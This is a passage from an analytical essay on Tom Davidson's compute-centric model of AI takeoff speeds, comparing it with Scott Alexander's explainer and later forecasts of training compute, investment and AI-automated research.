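With the wider gap, takeoff takes two years longer, but AGI arrives three years sooner. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives the same tradeoff for the full model, in which making takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by three years.

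The condition about AGI's difficulty is essential. If AGI is easier to train than Davidson thinks, it arrives sooner and takeoff is also faster, because the gap has to fit within a smaller increase in training compute between today's AI and AGI. His model therefore allows early AGI with either a fast or a slow takeoff. Davidson argues that if AGI doesn't arrive before 2060, it will probably be because training it takes a lot of compute and the gap is narrow, so no weaker AI arrives early enough to speed up the work.

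Whether a slow takeoff goes with an earlier AGI also depends on why takeoff is slow. Suppose the gap is six OOMs, but the tasks AI can't do hold up research so badly that growth rises only to 0.5 OOMs a year. Then takeoff lasts 12 years and AGI arrives after 27, three years later than with the four-OOM gap. In the full model, widening the gap to seven OOMs, making research bottlenecks more severe and removing the option of letting a weaker AI think for longer also gives a slower takeoff and a later AGI. These changes might well go together, since whatever makes the harder tasks difficult to automate could also limit how much AI helps researchers. The finding that a slower takeoff goes with an earlier AGI therefore comes from changing one input, and evidence for a slow takeoff isn't automatically evidence for an early AGI.

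Alexander makes a related argument with two graphs of progress. In the "slow" takeoff, AI contributes a little at first and then more and more, so the line curves upwards. In the "fast" takeoff, people make steady progress until some insight sends the line straight up. He writes that if you overlay the graphs, the slow line is higher at every point, so a slow takeoff is in some sense necessarily faster.

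"Faster" here means that AI reaches any given level at an earlier date, even though the rise itself takes longer. Whether the slow-takeoff line is higher everywhere depends on where Alexander draws the sudden jump in the "fast" line. If somebody has the decisive insight next year, the "fast" line moves ahead at once. Alexander sees this, and asks in a footnote whether the result is an artefact of his drawing. His more careful claim is that if a leap becomes possible at some level of progress, people will reach that level sooner with AI's help.

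This version assumes that the leap comes at a fixed level and that early AI helps in one scenario but not the other. Davidson's argument fixes the amount of effective compute that AGI needs and assumes that automation depends only on compute, so it includes no sudden leap. Both arguments rely on weak AI being useful to researchers, and both fail if the sudden insight could come at any time or if it reduces the compute needed to train AGI. Alexander does not mention Davidson's condition that AGI's difficulty stays the same, or the exchange of two years for three.

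### How the model spaces out the tasks

The model's code starts with the computation AI needs for 20% and 100% of tasks and uses a fixed pattern to fill in the other percentages. It divides the gap between 20% and 100% (AGI) into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale. It then places 50% of tasks four steps below AGI, 20% seven steps below, 10% eight and a half, 5% nine and a half, and the first task ten and a half. It draws straight lines between these points. The middle column below uses Davidson's best guesses, and the last column assumes AGI needs 1,000 times as much computation while the requirement for 20% stays the same.

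| Share of tasks AI can perform | AGI at 10³⁶ FLOP, gap of 4 OOMs | AGI at 10³⁹ FLOP, gap of 7 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.0 | 39.0 |
| 50% | 33.7 | 35.0 |
| 20% | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 10% | 31.1 | 30.5 |
| 5% | 30.6 | 29.5 |
| First task | 30.0 | 28.5 |

*(Each entry is a power of ten: 32.0 means 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms.)*

The change concerns only the hardest tasks, but it also makes the easiest ones easier, cutting the computation AI needs to perform 5% of tasks to about a twelfth of what it was. Investors in the model "wake up" to AI when it can automate 6% of tasks, so they now do so about two and a half years earlier. But deciding that the last tasks are harder than expected, perhaps because they need training by trial and error, is no reason to think investors will wake up sooner.

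Tying the early milestones to the 20% level removes this effect. Wake-up then stays where it was, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of the 8.6 years the original code gives for the harder AGI.

The opposite change has an equally odd result. Suppose that once AI can do 20% of tasks, a trick that needs no extra computation lets it do the rest. The gap is then zero, so the code sets every task's requirement at 10³² FLOP, including tasks that used to need 10³⁰. Wake-up comes three years later, and AGI comes only a little over a year sooner. If the early milestones are instead tied to the 20% level, wake-up doesn't move and AGI comes 3.4 years sooner.

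Davidson defends the link by arguing that if tasks are bunched closely together above 20%, they are probably bunched below it as well. That is a reasonable default when nothing else is known, but it fits poorly with his own expectation that the distance from about 1% to 20% is at least roughly as big as the distance from 20% to 100%. In the best-guess column, the first distance is about 1.9 OOMs and the second is four.

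Above 20%, the pattern leaves no room for a last group of tasks that are much harder to automate than the rest. Each extra OOM of computing adds about 18 percentage points of tasks between 20% and 50%, and about 22 points between 50% and 100%, so the last tenth of tasks takes less than half an OOM. If the last tenth took three OOMs instead, people would go on doing those tasks long after AI had taken over everything else. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* argues that AI able to do 90% of cognitive tasks would speed up research and attract so much money that the remaining tasks would soon be automated too. But that depends on how much the remaining tasks slow research, and the playground has no setting for making only the last tasks harder.

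The bottom of the table is easier to compare with events. In the best-guess scenario, AI can't readily perform any task until a training run uses 10³⁰ FLOP of effective compute. GPT-3 used about 10²³ in 2020. Even at the growth of 10.7-fold a year that John Crox's review found, the largest training run wouldn't reach 10³⁰ until around the end of 2026. Yet by July 2026 the best agent had reached 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index. That score isn't a share of the economy, and estimates of algorithmic progress are uncertain enough to move the date by a year or more, but the first tasks seem to have needed less compute than the best guess allows. If so, either AGI needs less than 10³⁶ FLOP, which in Davidson's model would suggest a faster takeoff, or the gap in compute between easy and hard tasks is wider than he supposed, which would suggest a slower one.

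## Money for training and the "wake-up"

The time it takes to cross four orders of magnitude depends on how fast the largest training run grows. Davidson first estimates this for human effort alone, as if companies trained each new AI, showed it off and never put it to work. People can then raise effective compute by making more chips, designing better ones, improving the algorithms, or giving one training run a larger share of the chips that exist. Converted into OOMs, his growth rates for a world that is trying hard are these:

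| What grows | Davidson's rate | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| World production of chips | Doubles every 3 years | 0.10 |
| FLOP per dollar | Doubles every 3 years at first, then faster | 0.10 at first |
| Software | Doubles every 2.2 years | 0.14 |
| Share of the world's chips in the largest run | Doubles about every year, up to a ceiling | 0.31 |

The four growth rates add up to 0.65 OOMs a year, close to Davidson's starting figure of 0.7. Once the share reaches its ceiling, only the other three factors keep growing. Their combined growth starts at 0.34 OOMs a year and speeds up as chip research yields results. Davidson puts it at about 0.4.

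Suppose the gap is four OOMs and a company can raise its share of the world's chips tenfold before it hits the ceiling. That covers one OOM. The other three have to come from factories, chip design and algorithms:

*3 OOMs ÷ 0.4 OOMs a year = 7.5 years, or about 8*

The share adds no extra time because it rises during the same years. The largest training run grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year for a little over three years and then by 0.4 a year, for an average of just over half an OOM a year. Davidson writes that the share triples each year, which doesn't match the 72% growth rate he gives beside it. Tripling would raise the initial growth rate above 0.8 OOMs a year, but the total would still be about eight years because the share adds only one OOM either way.

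Davidson calculates that closing a gap of only two orders of magnitude would take two to three years, because buying chips would close half of it. In *Takeoff speeds report*, he imagines a company arranging to buy most of a year's output from the chip maker TSMC or the chip designer Nvidia and using it for a training run 100 times as large as any before.

Bio Anchors assumed slower growth, at 0.36 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year at first and 0.26 later. At those rates, crossing four OOMs would take 11 to 15 years. In Davidson's full simulation, the crossing takes about 12 years without any contribution from AI, because the simulation includes delays that the toy case ignores. Adding AI's contribution to research and the economy shortens it to about five years.

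### Where the rates come from

Davidson calls the numbers behind the toy case wild guesses. *Takeoff speeds report* estimates how fast the world could expand chip production from the growth of TSMC's revenue (14–29%), the growth of munitions output in the Second World War (mostly 20–45%), and the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory. Davidson turns each into a plausible range and averages the midpoints, which gives 22%.

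The ceiling on the share is just as rough. Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, spent about ten hours estimating how much arithmetic the world's chips could do in a year. His estimates range from 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for separate graphics processors to 2 × 10²⁹ when ordinary processors in devices such as phones are included. Davidson assumes that one training run could use at most a tenth of this. The largest known run in July 2022 used about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so runs could grow by three to four orders of magnitude before reaching that limit. Davidson expected training budgets to grow much faster than the supply of chips, leaving room for only one or two orders of magnitude of growth by 2030.

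The more companies increase training spending before AI can do 20% of tasks, the less room they have to increase it afterwards. Davidson points out that larger training runs now would therefore make a very sudden takeoff later less likely. He doesn't conclude that companies should scale up, because doing so might also alert investors and bring AGI forward by many years.

### A trigger and a date

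The fast rates begin only at wake-up, when governments of powerful countries, heads of large technology companies and militaries realise that AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output. In *Takeoff speeds report*, investment then rises as fast as possible until it reaches trillions of dollars a year. Davidson thinks impressive demonstrations will probably be enough to trigger the wake-up, long before AI earns that much.

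The model defines wake-up by a threshold it can calculate, the point when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which Davidson calculates would be worth about $3 trillion a year. Investment in chip research then grows at 17% a year instead of 4%, and investment in software research at 25% instead of 20%. Even the much faster growth in chip investment takes time to have an effect, because progress depends on all the research done so far. Davidson calculates that this cumulative total takes about eight years to reach a growth rate of 10%.

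Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post leaves out the 6%. He writes that Davidson guesses wake-up will happen around 2034, "which now feels way too conservative", and wonders whether it has already happened. He isn't sure, because one of Davidson's analogies for it is a wartime footing, and AI funding in June 2023 didn't seem that obsessive. He also suggests that real investors wake up gradually and that the model uses a single moment for convenience. Davidson would agree, since he calls his investment assumptions "hacky".

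The 2034 wake-up date is a result of Davidson's simulation, not an assumption. Investors wake up when AI reaches 6% of tasks, and the year changes if AGI needs less computation or algorithms improve faster. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical guide on the model's website, therefore plots wake-up as a spread of years.

If money arrives early, what that implies depends on whether AI also reached 6% early. If it did, AI's abilities are ahead of schedule and the later milestones should come earlier too. If the money came first, Davidson's rule about investors was wrong, and AI is closer to 20% only to the extent that the extra money buys larger training runs. A reader who knows only the wake-up's date, and not its trigger, will probably take it as a forecast of investors' mood, conclude that Davidson was too cautious about them, and be unable to tell what else should change.

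Alexander also uses the wartime comparison for a different purpose than Davidson, who looked at munitions to estimate how quickly factories can expand. Davidson settled near the bottom of the wartime range because chips are much harder to make. Chip production that doubles every three years would fit his account of the world after wake-up, but few people would call that a war economy.

### "About an OOM per year"

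Alexander puts the largest AI systems of 2022 at about 10²⁴ FLOP. He says Davidson forecasts that this will rise "by about an OOM per year for a while", chiefly because investors will pay for bigger training runs. Alexander is right about the cause, since the share of chips is the largest item in Davidson's growth rates, but his rate is too high. Davidson's figure for human investment peaks at 0.7 OOMs a year, and only after wake-up. John Crox, whose review of the model Alexander later relied on, puts growth in the original interactive version at about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 OOMs.

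Davidson's random simulations also rule out an OOM a year for most of the period. Ten years before full automation, FLOP per dollar doubles every 3.1 years and software every 2.9, which together add 0.2 OOMs a year. Spending on the largest run would have to grow more than sixfold every year to supply the rest. One year before full automation, when AI is doing most of the research, the doubling times have fallen to 0.3 and 0.2 years, and chips and software alone add about 2.5 OOMs a year.

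Growth of an OOM a year in training compute is also hard to reconcile with wake-up in 2034. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI can do 6% of tasks at about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If the largest training run started from 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 and grew tenfold a year, it would reach that level in late 2028. Reaching it in 2034 requires average growth of about 0.55 OOMs a year, or less if a weaker AI can compensate for less training by using more compute at runtime. The two claims are consistent only if "for a while" means about three years.

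As a description of what happened next, though, an OOM a year was about right.

### Crox's new inputs

In 2025 Crox put growth rates measured by Epoch AI into Davidson's simulation. Epoch found that the physical compute used to train leading AI systems was growing four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year. Together these make effective compute grow about 12-fold a year.

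The simulation has settings for the growth of research effort and for how much algorithmic progress that effort produces, but none for the speed of progress itself. Crox kept Davidson's value for the second setting, 1.25 doublings of software per doubling of research. To get threefold progress a year, he had to set research effort to grow 2.4-fold a year, because 2.4 to the power of 1.25 is about three. Davidson had expected growth of about 25%. Laboratories can hardly keep more than doubling their research effort every year for long, so under the model the threefold rate should slow unless AI takes over much of the work. Crox built scenarios from these inputs and, in all but the most aggressive one, allowed for slower growth in both computation and algorithms.

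Crox's second change was to update how much of AI research could already be automated. He judged that companies could use the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to automate about 2.5% of the tasks. He estimated that training these systems had taken roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. In Davidson's model, AI that can do all tasks needs about six orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI that can do 1% of them. Starting from 2.5%, Crox estimated that full automation would take 2 × 10³² FLOP, one five-thousandth of Davidson's 10³⁶.

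| Inputs | Year of full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's best guesses | 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement for AGI | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox then built three scenarios by hand, in which full automation arrives in 2026, 2027–28 and about 2035. He summarises the result as full automation by around 2030.

The growth rates are rough estimates from data, while the 2.5% is a judgement. Crox concedes that it is hard to ground in evidence and that anything from 1% to 10% is possible. The figure also describes AI research, which Davidson thinks may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so using it to estimate when AI can do every job probably makes AGI look closer than it is. Each change alone brings full automation forward by at least five years, so half of the case for 2028 rests on the 2.5%, the weaker of the two inputs.

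### Alexander's retrospective

In February 2026, Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute, a figure from a table based on Crox's work. The table multiplies companies' willingness to spend, the falling price of computing and the length of training runs to get physical computation, then multiplies that by algorithmic progress. Alexander finds that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and prices, left out the lengthening of training runs, and were wrong mainly about algorithms.

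Alexander puts total growth in effective compute in the two forecasts at 3.6-fold a year, which is higher than in other accounts of them. *Takeoff speeds report* gives Bio Anchors an initial rate that works out at 2.3-fold, and Crox's figure for Davidson is 2.5-fold. Over five years, effective compute grows about 600-fold at Alexander's rate, 100-fold at Crox's, and 140,000-fold at the rate Epoch observed. The forecasts therefore missed by more than Alexander's table suggests.

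His explanation of the error starts with Cotra's main source, a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition systems released between 2012 and 2019 until each one matched AlexNet, a system from 2012. The 2019 system needed a forty-fourth of AlexNet's computation, and the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress towards human-level AI would be slower, because researchers can't test themselves directly against a system that nobody has built, so she lengthened the halving time to two or three years. But measured progress is much slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements. Alexander argues that matching AlexNet was an easy task, unlike pushing the frontier of AI.

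Halving every 16 months means algorithms improve 1.7-fold a year, compared with Cotra's 1.3 and the observed 3.0. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment to the paper's figure accounts for about 30% of the gap between her number and the observed one, so using the paper's figure unchanged would still have left about 70% of it.

Davidson's data on image recognition suggested that each doubling of research spending brought 2.5 doublings of software quality. The *Takeoff speeds report* halves this to 1.25 to stay consistent with Bio Anchors, which made the same adjustment.

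Alexander draws a lesson about sensitivity analysis, the practice of checking how much a forecast changes when its inputs change. He cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who objected that Bio Anchors used single values for important inputs where it needed ranges. With ranges, Alexander suggests, a formal analysis might have identified algorithmic progress as crucial. Davidson did let the returns to software research vary, from 0.8 to 5, and ranks them fourth among the inputs that matter most for takeoff speed. His central estimate of these returns was still too low, so forecasters who use sensitivity analysis to find the inputs that deserve more research still have to do that research.

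The retrospective also overstates the effect of the growth rates. Alexander writes that Davidson's model estimates AGI in 2030 when Crox recalculates it with Epoch's numbers. But with those numbers alone, Crox got full automation in late 2034. He got the earlier date only by also assuming a much lower requirement for AGI. This weakens Alexander's conclusion that Cotra's guesses about the requirement held up well and that correcting the growth rates would have been enough.

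In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a different doubt about the requirement from David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whom Davidson had thanked for feedback on his report. Cotra had estimated that the AI algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 OOMs less efficient than the brain, give or take one, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph objected that most of her comparisons had little to do with the state of AI in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

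If he is right, "2020 algorithms" is partly an arbitrary label. Twenty years of progress is more than two orders of magnitude at Cotra's rate and more than nine at the observed rate, so the estimate's date matters a great deal. Davidson based his requirement for AGI on Cotra's, so the objection also applies to his figure of 10³⁶. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it, but he left the question open and didn't revise his conclusions.

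### Whether investors have woken up

When Davidson wrote, the world spent perhaps $20 billion a year on AI chips, and the semiconductor industry invested about $130 billion a year in factories and equipment. In the three months to July 2026, Nvidia alone took in $89 billion from data centres, according to *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, 2026). *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' planned capital spending 77% above the previous year's.

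Growth of 77% a year is equivalent to 57% as a continuously compounding rate, the measure Davidson uses. This is faster than munitions output grew in most of the wartime economies he looked at, but slower than in the United States, where growth reached 80%. The comparison somewhat overstates the technology companies' growth, because their budgets also pay for buildings and power, and some of the increase may reflect higher chip prices, which Davidson leaves out of his estimate. Still, 57% is well over twice the 22% he expected for chip production after wake-up.

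Judging by their behavior, the largest technology companies have woken up. Davidson's description also includes governments and militaries, and total investment that he expects to stop rising at trillions of dollars a year. Four companies plan to spend $725 billion, a large part of that amount. When companies had announced hundreds of billions, Crox thought this still fell short of what Davidson meant and expected society at large to wake up in 2026.

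Nobody can say whether AI has passed the simulation's trigger of 6% of tasks, because no test measures the share of tasks that organisations could readily automate. The money for training may have come before that point. If so, companies are already raising the share of the world's chips that goes to a single training run, which will leave less room to raise it further when AI can do 20% of tasks.

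If spending on training can't grow any further, all four OOMs have to come from factories, chip design and algorithms, which takes ten years at Davidson's rate of 0.4 OOMs a year. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the rate rises to about 0.74 OOMs a year and the time falls to five and a half years. If spending can also grow by one more OOM, crossing the gap takes four years. Human investment alone would then cross it about as fast as Davidson's best-guess simulation does with AI's help, provided laboratories could keep expanding their research at the recent pace.

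## AI systems that do AI research

In Davidson's simulation, AI's contribution to AI research shortens the crossing from about 12 years to about five. Each better AI can do more of the research tasks, so laboratories get through more research each year. Effective compute then grows faster, and the next advance comes sooner.

Davidson counts AI's contribution task by task. If AI can do half the tasks in a research project, people can spend all their time on the other half, and output at least doubles. When AI takes over a share *x* of the tasks:

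*minimum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − x)*

Automating 20% of tasks makes research at least 1.25 times as fast, and automating 75% makes it at least four times as fast. The gain can be larger because laboratories can put far more AI labour into the automated tasks than people supplied, though ρ limits how much the extra labour helps. AI's speed-up also multiplies any growth in human effort. If a laboratory doubles its staff while AI doubles each person's output, it does four times as much research.

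Davidson assumes that research tasks are somewhat easier to automate than other work. AI that can do 20% of the economy's tasks might therefore do 40% of the tasks in AI research. That would make AI research at least 1.7 times as fast.

### Why returns above one matter

Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so more research may not accelerate progress. Whether it does depends on the returns to software research, which Davidson estimates at 1.25 doublings of software quality for each doubling of cumulative spending.

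If AI does all the software research and the number of chips stays fixed, each doubling of software quality lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But with returns of 1.25, cumulative research has to grow 1.74-fold (2 to the power of 1/1.25) for each doubling of software quality, so each doubling takes 1.74 times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers finish that work in 87% of the time the previous doubling took, and the following doubling is shorter again.

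If the returns are exactly one, the work needed for the next doubling grows as fast as the workforce, so every doubling takes equally long. If they are below one, the work grows faster than the workforce, so progress slows but continues. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month and that the AIs can work in parallel with no loss of efficiency.

| Returns | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to improve software 1,000-fold | Time to improve it 1,000,000-fold |
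|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 119% | 25 months | 14 years |
| 1 | 100% | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.25 | 87% | 6 months | 7 months |
| 2.5 | 66% | 3 months | 3 months |

Taken literally, returns of 1.25 imply an infinite number of doublings in less than eight months. Davidson calls this runaway process a "software-only singularity". He thinks it is more likely than not once AGI exists, but expects it to raise AI's total cognitive output by several orders of magnitude, not infinitely.

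The 1.25 figure only weakly supports that conclusion. Davidson calls the estimate of research spending behind it "shaky", and the acceleration disappears if the true figure is a fifth lower.

Alexander never gives this number or explains the threshold of one, which may be why one of his results puzzled him. He found two settings in the playground that could prevent an intelligence explosion. But when he chose the "conservative" preset and put those two back to normal, there was still no explosion, and he couldn't tell why. Low returns to software research are a likely cause, since at 0.8, the lowest value in Davidson's simulations, each doubling takes longer than the last.

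### A hundred million researchers

To show how strong the loop could be, Alexander quotes a sample problem from Davidson about how long the first AGIs would take to double the quality of AI software.

Suppose training AGI takes 10³² FLOP over four months. Four months is about ten million seconds, so the laboratory's chips must perform about 10²⁵ operations a second. After training, the laboratory uses 10% of this capacity, or 10²⁴ operations a second, to run AGIs that do software research. Each AGI needs 10¹⁶ operations a second, so the laboratory can run 10⁸, or 100 million, at once.

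Davidson then estimates how much work it takes to double software quality. If 20,000 people do it in two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He supposes that research will be 100 times harder by the time AGI arrives, so a doubling would then take four million researcher-years.

*4 million researcher-years ÷ 100 million researchers = 0.04 years, or about two weeks*

The answer in the quoted passage is about a month, and Alexander repeats it without comment. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

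A more serious problem is that Alexander treats the example as a rule, writing that once you can train an AI that does a lot of software research, you can run 100 million copies of it. The number of copies depends on the size of the training run, and the example's 10³² FLOP was deliberately low. With the 10³⁵ FLOP that Alexander gives elsewhere for human-level AI, the same calculation allows 100 billion copies. With 10²⁸ it allows only 10,000, half the number of human researchers in the example. Davidson lists among his doubts that if training AGI takes very little compute, the laboratory may not have enough chips to run a useful number of AGIs.

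The calculation also assumes that research gets 100 times harder, that each AGI does as much in a day as a human researcher, and that 100 million AGIs can work in parallel without loss. The first two assumptions are in the passage the explainer quotes, and Alexander adds the third himself with a joke about nine women producing one baby a month. He doesn't show how much the answer depends on each assumption.

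The 100-fold increase in difficulty fits the rest of the model, though it looks arbitrary. With returns of 1.25, research becomes 100 times harder after software has improved about 300-fold, or a little over eight doublings. At two years per doubling, that would take about 17 years, close to when Davidson expects AGI. At the threefold yearly improvement that Epoch measured, software would improve that much in about five years.

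The assumption that researchers can work perfectly in parallel is much harder to defend. People or AIs can duplicate one another's work, and some steps may have to wait for others. If each doubling of the workforce therefore makes research only 1.6 times as fast, going from 20,000 researchers to 100 million speeds research up about 320-fold instead of 5,000-fold. The first doubling of software then takes seven months instead of two weeks. Later doublings take even longer, because each requires 1.74 times as much work as the one before, while research becomes only 1.6 times as fast.

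Davidson's full model includes a penalty for parallel work, and he ranks this penalty as the third most important input for takeoff speed. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the blog Interconnects, makes the sceptical case that loss and repetition grow as laboratories add computing power and agents. Laboratories could avoid some of this by running fewer copies at higher speed, an option Alexander mentions in a footnote.

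Other estimates of the AI workforce are much smaller. *The AI explosion might never happen*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates 140,000 AI researchers at a time by scaling up from the computing behind ChatGPT when it had about 100 million users. They would be equivalent to perhaps a million people because they work around the clock and share information easily. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, illustrate their argument with 30,000 AIs that match top experts and think 30 times as fast as people, equivalent to about 900,000 researchers.

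A million researchers would need four years to do four million researcher-years of work. But a laboratory that reaches AGI with so few chips has probably done so before research has become 100 times harder. If research is only ten times harder by then, the first doubling takes about five months.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Davidson defines superintelligence as AI that very significantly surpasses people at about 100% of cognitive tasks. In the passage Alexander quotes, Davidson expects it one to twelve months after AGI, while his published summary says less than a year. He gives a range from his simulations for takeoff but not for the step from AGI to superintelligence, which he warns was not his main focus.

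His main reason is that human researchers were already doubling software quality about once a year. If AGIs provide more than ten times as much labour, the next doubling should take about a month. AGIs also don't sleep, may think much faster than people and will be better at some tasks. Chips should also be improving quickly by then, because AI will have spent years helping engineers design them and get more out of the factories.

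Davidson gives several reasons why this might not happen. Progress in software and hardware may have become much harder by the time AGI arrives. Researchers may have to wait for expensive experiments or for training runs that last months. If adoption is slow, AI may also have done little to improve chips before AGI exists. Even with the obstacles to software progress, he expects superintelligence within a year.

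Alexander quotes the forecast and its main reason, calls the forecast "an obvious implication of this model", and adds, "He who has ears to hear, let him listen." The quoted passage includes Davidson's warning that this was not his focus. Elsewhere in the post, Alexander discusses delays from waiting for experiments and chips, but he doesn't connect them to this forecast or mention that there might be too few AGIs.

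Whether the implication is obvious depends on how much software has to improve. The model can't settle this, because its scale of abilities stops at 100% of tasks. Davidson and Houlden use AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold increase might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. The 30,000 AIs in their example would become 30 million, and the gap in ability between each AI and the top human expert would be about three times the gap between that expert and an average one.

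If superintelligence requires that much improvement, the table above gives seven months with returns of 1.25, which supports Alexander. But it gives 20 months with returns of 1 and 14 years with returns of 0.8. His "obvious implication" therefore depends heavily on the value of returns, which he left out. If a thousandfold improvement is enough, superintelligence would take about two years even with returns of 0.8.

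The returns could also fall as AI passes human ability. *The AI explosion might never happen* describes ten million copies of an AI with an IQ of 180 designing a successor with an IQ of 190. Ten million copies of that successor then design one with an IQ of 195, and the series never passes 200. The essay suggests that this could happen if training has relied on human writing, which contains few examples of superhuman thought. In the comments, a reader objects that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, quickly went far beyond the best human players. But Go has clear rules and a definite winner, so a program can generate its own training games. Much research has no such clear test of success.

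By 2025 Davidson's view was more qualified than the passage in the explainer. He and Houlden place themselves between sceptics and people who expect extremely rapid, sustained growth. They give a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

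### Measuring the loop

Alexander had only his 1% guess about Codex, but laboratories have since published their own figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI and that this is speeding up its work. It adds that AI can't yet design and develop its successor alone, and that reaching that point is "not inevitable".

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect several of these figures:

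| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many in mid-2026 as in 2024 |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their productivity gain from Claude | About 4-fold |
| Productivity gain in a survey of technical workers by METR, which tests AI capabilities | 1.4- to 2-fold |
| How often Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people | 64%, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025 |
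| Share of OpenAI's research computing used to run AI for internal coding | Grew 100-fold in six months |

The measures all suggest that AI is doing more of the work, but none shows how much faster AI itself is improving. More lines of code don't necessarily mean more discoveries, and people may misjudge their own productivity. OpenAI's figure measures the company's research inputs, not its results. AI reportedly does better than people on some optimisation problems, even when the people have up to 40 hours, but often fails at complex debugging.

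Cunningham and colleagues then ask whether the loop is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating with no further growth in staff or chips. Their test multiplies three quantities:

*returns to research × research gained from better AI × improvement in AI from better algorithms > 1*

They estimate the returns by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithms have been improving about threefold a year, and laboratories' staff and chips have each been growing at about the same rate, so the returns are about one. Davidson put the same ratio at 1.25. With full automation, perfect parallel work and no other bottlenecks, the other two terms multiply to one, and the test becomes Davidson's condition that returns must exceed one. With their estimate of one, even full automation would leave the loop at the threshold.

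These figures also suggest a different explanation for Davidson's error about software. The number of staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, in line with the research growth Crox had to assume and much faster than Davidson expected. So his forecast could have been too slow even if his estimate of the returns was high enough.

For the rest of the test, the authors use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Algorithms must improve by about 15% to raise a model's score by one point. With returns of one, the loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself.

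The authors estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. If Claude now makes Anthropic's engineers four times as productive, their productivity has grown by a compounded 9% for each point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. The authors consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, whereas their comparison ends with Claude Opus 4.8.

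Their conclusion is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. One estimate they cite, which covers the whole training process, is tenfold a year. If research effort still grows threefold, the returns are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7% a point, so a gain of 9% would be enough. But with the twofold productivity gain at the top of METR's survey, the gain is only about 4% a point, which is below the threshold on either estimate.

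The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the authors think the gain per point is rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 thought a large acceleration was unlikely. Experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave 8%.

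The loop could also accelerate without producing superintelligence in Davidson's sense. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broader abilities the economy needs. AI might advance very quickly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but slowly at work that is harder to judge. Davidson's single scale of effective compute can't represent this, because it treats better algorithms as progress towards every task.

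Ho and Whitfill (2025) report in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experts disagree wildly about how a million AIs better than the best human researchers would affect the pace of progress. Laboratories could test part of this by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper first step, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers and the same computing power, and then with twice the computing power and the same researchers.

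## Limits on the speed-up

Alexander introduces the limits with an imaginary argument about a superintelligent AI that can design a starship in seconds. Skeptics compare it to a visitor who takes the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome. Even with every Roman helping, the visitor would need centuries to build up the coal, oil, steel, aluminium, plastics and microchip industries before starting on the aircraft. Believers reply that the AI can design robots to build the factories. The skeptics ask who will build the robots, and the believers suggest retooled machines, engineered microbes or nanomachines. Alexander thinks the debate persists because it depends on what something much smarter than people could invent.

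The dialogue gives newcomers a good sense of why 100 million AI researchers might not do 100 million times the work of one. Alexander also applies it sensibly to AI, where better code needs no factory but new chips do, and where nobody can skip the months a large training run takes. The dialogue works less well as an introduction to Davidson's method. The Romans have to build their industries in order, whereas Davidson's formula for bottlenecks describes a project that needs many kinds of work at once, with no sequence of steps. The formula sets how far plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another.

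### What partial automation can add

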